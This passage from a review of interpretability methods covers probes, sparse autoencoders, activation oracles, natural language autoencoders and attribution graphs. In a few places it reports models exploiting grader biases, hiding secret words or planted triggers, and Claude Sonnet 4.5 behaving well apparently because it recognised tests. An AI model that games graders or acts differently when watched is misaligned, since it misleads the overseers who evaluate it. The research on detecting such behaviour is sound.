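Averaging the scores lost information about direction, but the averages predicted the size of the effects at least as well as the scores for single sentences did. The correlations between the scores and the effects were all modest, partly because SHAP explained the small classifiers while the effects came from the language model itself. For the neural network classifier, SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method correlated much more strongly with one another, at between 0.42 and 0.80. An analyst who took that agreement as evidence of accuracy would have overestimated how well any of them predicted the effects.

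## Inspecting the inside of a neural network

Feature-effect curves and most importance scores need only query access. An analyst with access to a network's internals can also read its activations, which are the numbers its units produce for a given input, and change them partway through the calculation to see how the output changes.

The network that implements the payment screen has two units, which compute $\max(0, a-d)$ and $\max(0, d-a)$, where $a$ is the card country and $d$ the delivery country. It blocks a payment if the two outputs add up to more than one half.

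| Card country | Delivery country | First unit | Second unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Home | 0 | 0 | Pass |
| Home | Foreign | 1 | 0 | Block |
| Foreign | Home | 0 | 1 | Block |
| Foreign | Foreign | 0 | 0 | Pass |

Reading the first unit shows that it responds only to a home card with a foreign address. Changing it from 0 to 1 during a payment with a home card and a home address makes the network block that payment. Queries alone could not reveal either fact, because networks with different units can produce the same four outputs.

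Language models have far more internal values to inspect. They process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and typically compute a list of several thousand numbers for every token at each of several dozen layers.

### What a unit responds to

The simplest technique, activation viewing, finds the inputs in a large collection that most activate a given unit. A person or a language model then looks for what those inputs have in common and labels the unit accordingly.

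The best-known early discovery inside a language model was the sentiment neuron. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without labels showing which reviews were favourable. When they fitted linear classifiers to the network's activations, they found one unit whose values on film reviews formed two separate clusters, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A threshold on this unit classified 92.30% of the film reviews correctly, while a classifier that used all 4,096 units reached 92.88%.

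Radford and colleagues also held the unit at 1 or −1 while the network wrote new reviews. The reviews were positive at 1 and negative at −1, although some of the negative ones still contained positive sentences.

A label obtained this way describes the unit's behaviour on the inputs the analyst collected, and it may not hold elsewhere. On reviews of local businesses, the network's activations did no better than standard methods that count words and phrases. The researchers suggested that the network had not learned to detect qualities such as hospitality and atmosphere, which rarely come up in product reviews. The small gap between 92.30% and 92.88% shows only that the other 4,095 units add little to this one. They may still contain a lot of information about sentiment, and might do nearly as well without it.

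### Probes

Many properties are spread over a large number of units, so viewing units one at a time would miss them. A probe is a small classifier, often a linear one, that an analyst trains to predict a property from the activations. The analyst trains it on the activations for a set of inputs, with the correct label for each. Its accuracy on new inputs shows how well it can recover the property, but high accuracy does not show that the network relies on that property.

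Suppose someone adds a third unit, which copies the billing currency, to the payment screen and gives that unit a weight of zero in the final sum. A probe could read the currency from the unit with 100% accuracy, although the unit doesn't affect any payment.

Trained networks can behave in the same way. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, studied networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of these networks only on pairs of sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes recovered the tense of new sentences from one such network with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing.

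Much of this information came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started the same type of network from random vectors, the accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. But in a separate test on artificial data, networks encoded properties well above chance even when the properties were pure noise with respect to the task.

### Control tasks

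A probe can also score well by learning the task itself. If the activations merely identify each word, a probe for parts of speech can memorize that "dog" is a noun, even if the network has never represented nouns as a category. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45 parts of speech and kept it fixed wherever the word appeared. The network has no reason to represent these tags, so a probe can learn them only by memorizing which word has which tag. The difference between the two results is the probe's selectivity:

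$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

They tested this on ELMo, an early language model.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe could memorize almost anything, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make words easier to identify.

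Low selectivity means that we can't tell what the probe has exploited, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. It does not show that a property is missing. The measure itself is also open to question. The method tested in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. The paper therefore questions whether success on a control task is due to the probe alone. A probe has to identify each word from the activations before it can recall the tag, so the activations probably account for some of that success.

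A good control also has to account for any shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying a state from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will recover the answer. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The control therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, all 50 main probes still scored higher than the control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

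Control tasks help to establish that the information comes from the activations, but not that the network uses it.

### Changing the activations

To find out whether a network uses a property, the analyst has to intervene. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties, such as part of speech, from the activations of the language model BERT and measured how much its predictions of missing words changed. They found that a probe's accuracy in reading a property was unrelated to how much the property mattered to those predictions. Another common intervention, called patching, copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another.

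Interventions can also mislead. The two units of the payment screen can't both be active, because $a-d$ and $d-a$ can't both be positive. An analyst who sets both to 1 creates a state that no payment could produce, just as a partial dependence plot can be based on 80-year-olds with the hearts of young adults. Removing one property may also remove others correlated with it.

A network may use a unit even when an intervention on that unit has no effect. Suppose the screen had two copies of its first unit. With either copy switched off, the sum would still be above one half for a home card with a foreign address, so the network would still block the payment. The analyst would have to switch off both copies to see that they affect the decision.

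### Sparse autoencoders

Probes require the analyst to name a property in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a way to look for candidates without doing so. It takes a large collection of activations and learns a long list of directions $d_1, d_2, \dots$ such that a few of them are enough to approximate any activation $h$:

$$h \approx \text{constant} + \sum_j z_j d_j, \qquad z_j \ge 0,\ \text{most } z_j = 0.$$

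Training rewards close approximations that use few directions. Researchers usually call these directions features or latents, but calling them components avoids confusion with a model's input features. Training may produce anywhere from a few thousand to more than a million components, and researchers must still use activation viewing to find out what each one responds to.

The labels can be wrong or too broad. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a component of the language model Gemma 2 labelled "mentions of living rooms". It separated English sentences with and without the phrase almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. On French translations the score fell to 0.64, and the component did not respond to the French phrase at all. Another component responded to Italian subjects but was automatically labelled "names of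 researchers and scientific authors".

If components match the concepts that a model uses, classifiers built from a few of them should need less training data and be less affected by errors in it. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 classification tasks, such as recognizing front-page headlines. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 components that differed most between the two classes and fitted a linear classifier to them. They also trained five kinds of standard classifier directly on the activations. They then chose the best method for each task on validation data, as a practitioner would, once with the SAE classifiers among the options and once without. Finally, they compared the results on test data.

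Adding the SAE classifiers did not help on average, whether training data were plentiful, scarce or unbalanced. Compared with logistic regression, they also did no better with mislabelled training data and often did worse on inputs unlike the training data. They beat the standard methods on 2.2% of the datasets. That share rose to 19.6% when they could use every token of a text instead of just the last one, but fell to 8.7% when the standard methods could too.

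Kantamneni and colleagues found some interesting components. One appeared to separate human text from AI text but responded mainly to punctuation, because the AI texts in that dataset more often ended with a full stop. But they could also find this flaw in the dataset with logistic regression.

Nobody knows the true concepts inside a real language model, so *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations built from known components. Probes recovered the 4,096 most common components with an average F1 score of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. The probes had an advantage because they were trained with the correct labels, but their higher score shows that a linear classifier could recover information from the activations that the SAEs missed.

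Interventions on the components of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can also fail to change a model's behavior. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of verb agreement in GPT-2. Researchers copied the values of five components from one prompt into another to change which verb form the model preferred. With a standard SAE, this worked for none of the 512 prompts. Two modified SAEs raised the success rate to 9.1% and 7.1%. The edits did not change the part of each activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, and this part may have carried the original verb form.

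### Descriptions in ordinary language

Since 2024, researchers have also trained language models to describe activations in words. Such a model, called a verbalizer, is usually a copy of the model under inspection. It receives activations in place of some of the tokens in its prompt and answers a question about the activations.

A verbalizer's fluent answer may come from its own knowledge rather than from the activations it reads. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions about facts such as a country's currency. A trained verbalizer that read a Llama model's activations answered 64% correctly, as did an ordinary copy of Llama that saw only the original text. The researchers then taught the inspected model invented facts about fictional people, and the verbalizers got none of them right. When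 they taught such facts to the verbalizer instead, it answered correctly 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question, although the activations could not have contained those facts.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalizers, which they call oracles, on a wider range of tasks, with about a million examples in all. They then used them to inspect models with a known secret. When a model hinted at a secret word but never said it, the oracles named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. For secret instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. In a version of the test with fictional people, the oracles for open models answered about 14% of the questions correctly, up from 5% without training, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35% correctly. The oracles recover some information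 that never appears in the text, but most of their answers about secret words and fictional people were wrong, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that they often answer even when they have little evidence.

An auditor who can list the possible answers in advance gets better results by having the oracle score each one. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) found that this made all four oracles tested more accurate, and that the scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than any other confidence measure.

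Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) describe an activation without using a question, which could itself suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), mostly at the AI company Anthropic, introduced them in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A verbalizer turns the activation $h$ into a few short paragraphs, and a second model, the reconstructor, estimates the activation from this text alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction. After some initial training on summaries of texts, the reconstructions accounted for 30 to 40% of the variation in the activations. Training with the reward raised this share to between 60 and 80%.

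### Checking the descriptions

A high reconstruction score does not show that every claim in a description is true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a description may identify an activation well enough to reconstruct it, but reconstruction does not test what the description adds about the activation's role in producing the output. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions, removing a true claim harmed reconstruction more on average than removing a false one, but the effect was too noisy to check individual claims.

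Many claims in the descriptions were false. If a text was about a dynasty, for example, a description might name one of its kings whom the text never mentioned. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and so were claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training in these experiments. But *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that unsupported details increased with training on three other model families. A training signal based on more than reconstructing a single activation limited the increase without making the descriptions less useful.

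Interventions provide stronger evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before the model had written anything, the description of its activation at the end of that line already contained the rhyme "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words. They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. About half the time, the model ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house".

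That edit might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. In another test, the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the model gave even numbers although the user had asked for odd ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common, although the edit did not mention odd numbers. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

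NLAs also appear to detect when a model internally represents that it is being tested but does not write this down. This cannot be confirmed directly, so the researchers varied conditions that should make such awareness more or less likely. NLA descriptions suggested awareness of a test in 4% of ordinary coding sessions, but in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model's output never mentioned a test. Steering the model's activations towards or away from the idea of a test moved the measure in the expected direction, and making the prompts more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged. The measure is therefore useful for comparing conditions, but its absolute level means little.

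In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) partly address the worry that descriptions only repeat what is in the text. They asked the small model Qwen3-8B for the age group or native language of a text's author, or the period in which a book was written. For almost all of their 32 ways of asking, it answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 was even more accurate from the text alone, so the text did contain the clues. The descriptions revealed information that the small model had extracted but could not report when asked.

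Descriptions of a model's internals may not reveal why it behaved as it did. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours and tested their causes by editing the prompts. For example, one model gave the wrong range for a function with parameters named "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". They then asked other language models to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. These predictions were no better with the help of oracles, NLAs or SAEs than with the transcript alone. The tools usually identified both the behaviour and the relevant part of the prompt, but the NLA descriptions explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

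### Showing that a property is absent

In one experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, an automated auditor investigated a model that had secretly learned to exploit known biases in the system that graded its answers. NLAs trained just before the middle of the network helped the auditor discover this behavior. NLAs trained two thirds of the way through detected particular biases but never the general idea of grader bias. SAEs at the earlier layer had a component for one bias, adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the general idea. An inspector who used only the SAEs or the later NLAs could have wrongly concluded that the model had not learned the general idea.

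The logic behind this is simple, and *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) sets it out formally. Let $\varphi(s)$ be the model's internal representation of a situation $s$, and let $p$ be any method of reading it. Then

$$p(\varphi(s_1)) \neq p(\varphi(s_2)) \;\Rightarrow\; \varphi(s_1) \neq \varphi(s_2),$$

but the reverse does not hold if $p$ gives the same reading for two different representations. In the payment screen, a probe that adds up the two units gives 1 for both kinds of mismatched payment. It shows that the network distinguishes mismatched payments from matching ones, but it can't show whether the network distinguishes the two kinds of mismatch. The units do distinguish them.

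Bazzani and Mossing list three reasons why information may not appear in an NLA's description: the activation may not contain it, it may not help with reconstruction, or the NLA may not have learned to report it yet. Longer training made the second problem worse in some of their tests, where scores for historical period and mathematical reasoning fell even as reconstruction improved. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes how activation oracles can also fail to report a concept that is present in the activations.

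Using several methods helps because each may detect what another misses. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) uses the analogy of two iron filings, one of them magnetized, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. But an inspector can't know in advance which method will reveal such a difference.

An inspector who claims that a network lacks some property first has to specify the property and the layers, tokens and inputs that the claim covers. The inputs matter because a model with a hidden trigger may show no sign of the triggered behaviour until the trigger appears. The inspector also has to specify whether the network doesn't contain the information or just doesn't use it. Showing that the network doesn't use the information requires interventions that remove every copy of it, on all the inputs in question.

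The inspector would then need a method that loses no information, which is possible for the payment screen. Its activations are identical for the two kinds of matching payment, so neither a probe nor any later step in the network could distinguish them. This proves that the distinction is absent, but the proof depends on being able to check every input and every unit.

For a large model, the realistic alternative is to measure how often the method misses a property that is known to be there. Researchers can plant the property in copies of the model and count how often the inspection finds it. Suppose that a property is present with probability $\pi$, that the inspection finds it with probability $s$ when it is present, and that there are no false alarms. If the inspection finds nothing, the probability that the property is present anyway is

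$$\frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s) + 1 - \pi}.$$

If the starting probability is 10% and a method that finds the property 95% of the time finds nothing, the probability falls to about 0.6%. With a method that succeeds 21% of the time, as the oracles did with secret words, it falls only to about 8%. These figures assume that a planted property is as easy to find as one that arose in normal training. That may be too optimistic, because the three tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested on naturally occurring behaviours had all been useful in earlier tests with planted ones.

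## Replacing a language model's internals with readable parts

Probes and verbalizers describe what a language model represents at one point in its calculation, but not how the model gets from a prompt to an output. A readable surrogate could show this, but a single tree or rule list is not practical. A tree tests input features, and a language model's only input features are tokens at particular positions. A test such as whether the 37th token is "not" means something different in every text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token prompts, and for each one the model returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A short tree can imitate the model only on a narrow task, such as choosing between "he" and "she" in a fixed template.

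Some researchers therefore build the surrogate by replacing each step of the model's calculation with parts that people can label. They then trace how these parts produce an output. They call this work mechanistic interpretability. A circuit is a set of connected parts that produces one behaviour.

### Transcoders

Most language models are transformers, which alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process each token separately. Each token has a list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and updates by adding its own result. The units of an MLP layer are hard to label because many respond to several unrelated things.

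A sparse autoencoder splits a layer's activation into components that are easier to label, but it does not show how the layer computed that activation. A transcoder imitates the computation itself. It predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, using many components, only a few of which are active at a time.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced the best-known method of this kind at Anthropic. They use cross-layer transcoders, in which a component reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. Let $x^k$ be the residual stream at layer $k$. The activations $a^k$ of the components at that layer, and the estimated output $\hat y^\ell$ of the MLP at layer $\ell$, are

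$$a^k = \sigma(E^k x^k), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} D^{k \to \ell} a^k.$$

The matrices $E$ and $D$ contain learned weights, and $\sigma$ sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training minimizes the squared difference between $\hat y^\ell$ and the true output $y^\ell$, plus a penalty on active components.

Letting components write to later layers shortens the chains of components. In one analogy about capital cities, separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven components that all represented Copenhagen, each activating the next. The cross-layer version reduced this chain to components in the first layer.

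Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million components, with an average of 88 active per token and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million components, with an average of 235 active per token and an error of about 21.7%.

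### The replacement model

A replacement model uses the transcoder in place of all the MLP layers and keeps the original attention layers. It returns a prediction for any prompt, so it is a global surrogate, although only its MLP part is readable.

For the 18-layer model, the best replacement model matched the original's most likely next token on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues left out prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so agreement on ordinary text may be higher. That is still far below the fidelity of the surrogate trees that researchers extract from small classifiers. One reason is that each layer receives activations that the errors of earlier layers have already changed, so errors accumulate.

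To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct these errors. They run the original model, record the difference between the true and estimated output of each MLP layer at each token,

$$e^\ell = y^\ell - \hat y^\ell,$$

and add it back as a fixed error term. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and some scaling factors at their values from the original run. The result, called the local replacement model, gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

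The error terms guarantee this agreement, so it is no evidence that the components are right. The rule "always pass" would also match the payment screen on any one payment if the analyst added the right correction for that payment. Better tests of the components are how much the local replacement model depends on the error terms and whether it still behaves like the original when someone changes it.

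### Attribution graphs

With the attention patterns and scaling factors fixed, the input to each component is a simple sum of contributions from earlier ones. If component $s$ has activation $a_s$ and a total connection weight of $w_{s \to t}$ to component $t$, its contribution is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}.$$

An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows. The arrows lead from the prompt's tokens and the error terms, through the active components, to the most likely outputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the parts of the graph that influence the output most.

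Two scores measure how much of the graph the readable parts account for. Completeness is the share of the inputs to the graph's nodes that comes from components or prompt tokens rather than error terms, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more. The replacement score is stricter and counts only influence that runs all the way from the prompt to the output. On one sample prompt, before any pruning, completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61, so 39% of the influence on the output came from error terms, which nobody can interpret. With separate transcoders for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37.

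Pruning lowers completeness further, because whatever the analyst removes counts as error. The table shows the effect for a prompt that asks for an acronym.

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A graph of 55 nodes is still hard to read, so the researchers group components with similar roles by hand and label each group.

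### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completed the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have done this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or it might have used a memorized direct link between Dallas and Austin.

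The graph showed both routes. Components for Dallas activated components for Texas, and components for the word "capital" activated a group that promotes the names of capitals. The Texas components and this group together activated components that promote "Austin". A more direct path also ran from Dallas to Austin.

Lindsey and colleagues then tested the graph on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group, left the group for capitals largely unchanged, and made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing the group for capitals made it give answers that were not capitals. Finally, they replaced the components for Texas with those for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

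The swap is the best evidence of the three, because a memorized link between Dallas and Austin would not by itself lead a model to name the capital of California. Changes in the components themselves are weaker evidence, because the way the researchers intervene guarantees some of them. The researchers therefore rely mainly on changes in the model's output.

Labels for a model's components remain a weak point even where researchers can check them fully. Ameisen and colleagues studied how Haiku adds two-digit numbers, where they could test all 10,000 problems. For 36 + 59, one path estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When they suppressed the components for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing those for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The researchers also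 mistook a component that detects the pair 6 and 9 for one that detects sums ending in 5, until they plotted the responses to all the problems. They could not make a complete plot for a component that seems to stand for refusal, because nobody can list every relevant input.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter.

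Many of the failures involve attention. When Haiku was asked what year the Second World War ended, it chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to components that respond to text after a "B", but did not show why the model chose B. The model had chosen it by directing attention to the correct answer, and the graph treats attention patterns as fixed. The completeness score does not reflect this gap, because a fixed attention pattern produces no error term. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* lists a method from July 2025 that explains attention patterns through interactions between components and adds them to the graphs.

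Graphs can fail to explain how a model responds to unusual prompts. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so nobody could trace why the model refused. Graphs also omit inactive components, although a model may answer a question because the components that would make it decline have been suppressed.

Other groups can now look for such failures. According to Neuronpedia, several have re-implemented attribution graphs for open models, including versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen.

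### The right output by the wrong route

A transcoder can also reproduce every layer's output and still misrepresent how the model computed it. Suppose a larger payment screen passes a payment only if the countries match and the amount is small. Its first layer computes whether the countries match, and its second layer combines that result with the amount.

A faithful transcoder has components for matching countries in the first layer, and one in the second layer that combines a match with a small amount. For a small payment with matching countries, one component in each layer is active. A cross-layer transcoder can instead learn four components in the first layer, one for each combination of matching countries (both home or both foreign) and amount (small or large). All four write "match" to the first layer's output, and the two for small amounts also write "pass" to the second layer's output.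 Only one component is active for any matching payment, so the penalty on active components favours this version.

Both transcoders give the correct output at both layers for every payment. But if an analyst erases the "match" signal between the layers, the real network blocks the payment, while the four-component version predicts no change. *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* shows this kind of rewriting in a small logical model whose true circuit is known, and reports preliminary signs of it in real language models.

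Ameisen and colleagues ran many interventions, which can reveal the difference. The influence a graph assigned to one component over another correlated fairly well (0.72) with the effect of switching the first one off. When they changed activations in both the original and the local replacement model, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for neighbouring steps than for long chains.

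### Models with few connections

Transcoders try to make a model easier to interpret after training, whereas Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained models to be easier to interpret from the start in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit could connect to only a few others. In the terms of the 2018 survey, this approach is closer to transparent design than to model explanation.

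The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task with every other unit fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error. Performance dropped severely when the researchers removed the circuit and kept everything else.

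One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. An early layer computes two signals, one for the presence of a quotation mark and one for whether it is single or double. A later attention layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

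Gao and colleagues also used a circuit for nested lists to predict a new failure. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. A long list should therefore dilute this average and lead the model to close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The full model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a new failure is much more convincing evidence for an explanation than fitting known outputs.

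Gao and colleagues worked out three circuits by hand, which they had chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers expect that sparse models will never match the most capable models. As a partial remedy, they trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of an ordinary model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across the bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

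*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), a follow-up, examines individual weights rather than selected circuits. It finds that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in sparse models can be interpreted one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models. This partly answers the objection that the 2025 circuits were hand-picked, but it does not lower the cost of training.

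### Explanations that shorten proofs

Researchers usually judge a circuit by testing it on a sample of inputs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a stricter approach, which measures how much the explanation helps to prove something about the model. The analyst turns an explanation $E$ into a program $V(\theta, E)$, which uses the model's weights $\theta$ to compute a guaranteed lower limit on the model's accuracy. A good explanation yields a high limit from a short calculation.

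Suppose the payment screen's network receives 50 more yes-or-no features. Without understanding how the network works, the only way to prove that it always follows the rule is to run all $2^{52}$ inputs, about 4.5 quadrillion. An analyst who knows that the network uses only the two countries can check that the other 50 features have weights of zero and then run just four inputs.

Now suppose these 50 weights are not quite zero, and each irrelevant feature raises or lowers the final sum by 0.02. Without these changes, the sum is 0 for matching countries and 1 for mismatched ones, and the network blocks a payment if the sum is above 0.5. In the worst case, all 50 features change the sum in the same direction and shift it by 1, enough to reverse any decision. A proof that allows for the worst case on every payment therefore cannot guarantee that any decision is correct, although with random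 values the screen would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) ran into this obstacle in practice. It studied small transformers with one attention layer and no MLP layers, trained to find the largest of several numbers. Better understanding of a model made the proofs shorter, and less faithful explanations loosened the bounds on its performance. But small errors without any pattern added up in the proofs, and the paper suggests replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of the typical case. The proofs also revealed nothing qualitatively new about the models. Proving a chatbot's accuracy would pose a further difficulty, because it requires an exact definition of the right answer.

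### Several circuits for one behaviour

More than one circuit may pass every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and had learned to detect whether two inputs differ, the same rule the payment screen uses for blocking.

Méloux and colleagues found 85 different circuits within this network that each computed the rule perfectly on their own. Each circuit also had several valid interpretations as a series of logical steps, 536 on average. For example, "home card and foreign address, or foreign card and home address" and "at least one country is home, but not both" describe the same rule but use different intermediate steps. The researchers also started from two candidate procedures and looked for matching activations in the network.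 They found matches for both, and interventions on these activations had exactly the effects that each procedure predicted.

Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several rules at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation.

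Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found a milder version of the problem in language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a sequence they had already seen, for example by producing "D" after "A B C D" and a later "A B C". The researchers extracted 75 circuits, some using common words and others using rare ones. The circuits for rare words were larger and had different connections, which might suggest that the models copy rare words differently from common ones.

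Further tests gave no reliable evidence of this. Connections found with one group of words also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the extraction with the same group of words gave different circuits. The extraction algorithm removes connections one at a time, and when several are interchangeable, small differences determine which ones it keeps. The same tests did detect the difference in a separate task designed to require two mechanisms.

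Researchers can also make the reverse mistake of treating several mechanisms as one. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found on one version of a task often fail on other versions, which suggests that a model can use several mechanisms for what people call a single task. The paper therefore groups examples by how the model processes them, then looks for a circuit in each group. In both studies, testing a circuit on inputs not used to find it was more informative than comparing diagrams.

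Whether uniqueness matters depends on the claim. Someone who wants to predict which payments the network blocks can use any of the 85 circuits. But an analyst cannot report that the network "first checks whether at least one country is home" if another procedure without that step passes the same tests.

### Complete or partial understanding

Researchers disagree about whether to keep aiming for a complete account. At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Nanda had already told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead. The team now chooses a practical problem, finds a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first.

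Its main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for harmful behaviour. The model misbehaved in 0% of them, apparently because it recognized that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on a single pair of prompts to find a direction that represented this awareness, then subtracted it. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The researchers did not need to know how the model recognized a test, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this method. They acknowledge that it is hard to be sure the edit removes only awareness of the test, so some of the increase may be a side effect.

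The team also cites its own experience of spending much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations, while learning little about what they were good for. It learned more from practical tests, some of which went badly. It considers a complete account far out of reach, partly because reconstruction errors show no sign of disappearing and because networks compensate when researchers switch off a part, which obscures what that part does.

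Leo Gao, who led the work on sparse models, gives the opposing view in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, writing on his own behalf rather than OpenAI's. He compares partial tools to debugging a program by printing a few values, and full understanding to using a debugger, which exposes wrong assumptions the programmer did not know they had made. A method that works for unknown reasons may also stop working without warning on a new kind of model.

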